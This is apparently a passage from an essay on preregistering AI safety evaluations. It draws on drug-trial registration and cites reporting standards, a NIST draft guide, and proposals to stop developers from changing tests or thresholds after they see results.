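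The drug cases give a reason not to expect too much from approval alone. The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, but doctors prescribed it to them while a misleading article was in circulation. An approval rule controls what a company may sell or promote, but it doesn't make the company's publications accurate. Many of the misleading articles were eventually exposed because regulators had the plans and data and outsiders could obtain some of them. A government could require AI developers to file the same kind of record without giving any official the power to block a release.

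### Registering AI tests in advance

Carro and colleagues propose a smaller step, *preregistration*, in which testers file a dated plan before collecting any results. The plan states the purpose of the evaluation, the choice of tests and the method of analysis. Testers may depart from it but must explain why in the final report. They can publish the plan or give it only to a trusted outsider. The private option matters in AI because a developer could train a model on published test questions, and a criminal could learn from a published weapons test.

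*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, they must also state whether they registered beforehand how they would interpret the results. A company that had committed to calling a model dangerous at a score of 40% couldn't later raise the threshold to 50% without anyone noticing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

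Carro and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute already preregisters tests and has said that doing so speeds up the work. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls for compulsory preregistration in AI research. It concedes that researchers in other fields have found preregistration stressful and slow, although they recommend it overall.

Preregistration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly treat 2,000 patients and then register the trial as new, but a developer could run a test, see the score and file the plan the same day as if the test hadn't been run. Carro and colleagues suggest having outsiders review the plan and possibly require changes, so that a developer who already had results would risk having to redo the work.

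A better safeguard is to register the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this for research that uses language models, where scientists can try different models and settings until they get the result they want. On 25 March 2026, after trying their method on 14 existing models, the researchers registered the procedure and the rules for which future models would qualify. They later applied the procedure to six models released after that date, but treated only the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test. Outside testers could do the same with safety tests of released models. A developer would find it harder to prove that it hadn't already tried the tests on an early version.

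A fixed plan can also miss new dangers. OpenAI's staff discovered some failures of its long-running model only by using it, and no plan written beforehand would have included them. Preregistration allows unplanned tests, but a developer that reported only the planned ones would repeat the mistake of the VIGOR paper, which treated heart attacks as outside the study's original purpose.

Newer proposals try to deal with evidence that developers can't publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to sort safety claims by how much evidence reviewers can see. Researchers whose evidence is too dangerous to publish would show it to a confidential panel. If they couldn't do that either, they could still describe the result but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe enough to release. The rule is sensible, but a conference can enforce it only on the papers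 it receives, and developers can publish system cards without submitting them to a conference.

The official guidance is also voluntary. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft guide with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a question about whether a test's builders publicly registered its design beforehand. Readers who saw an honest "no" would at least know that the developer could have chosen the test after seeing how its model performed.
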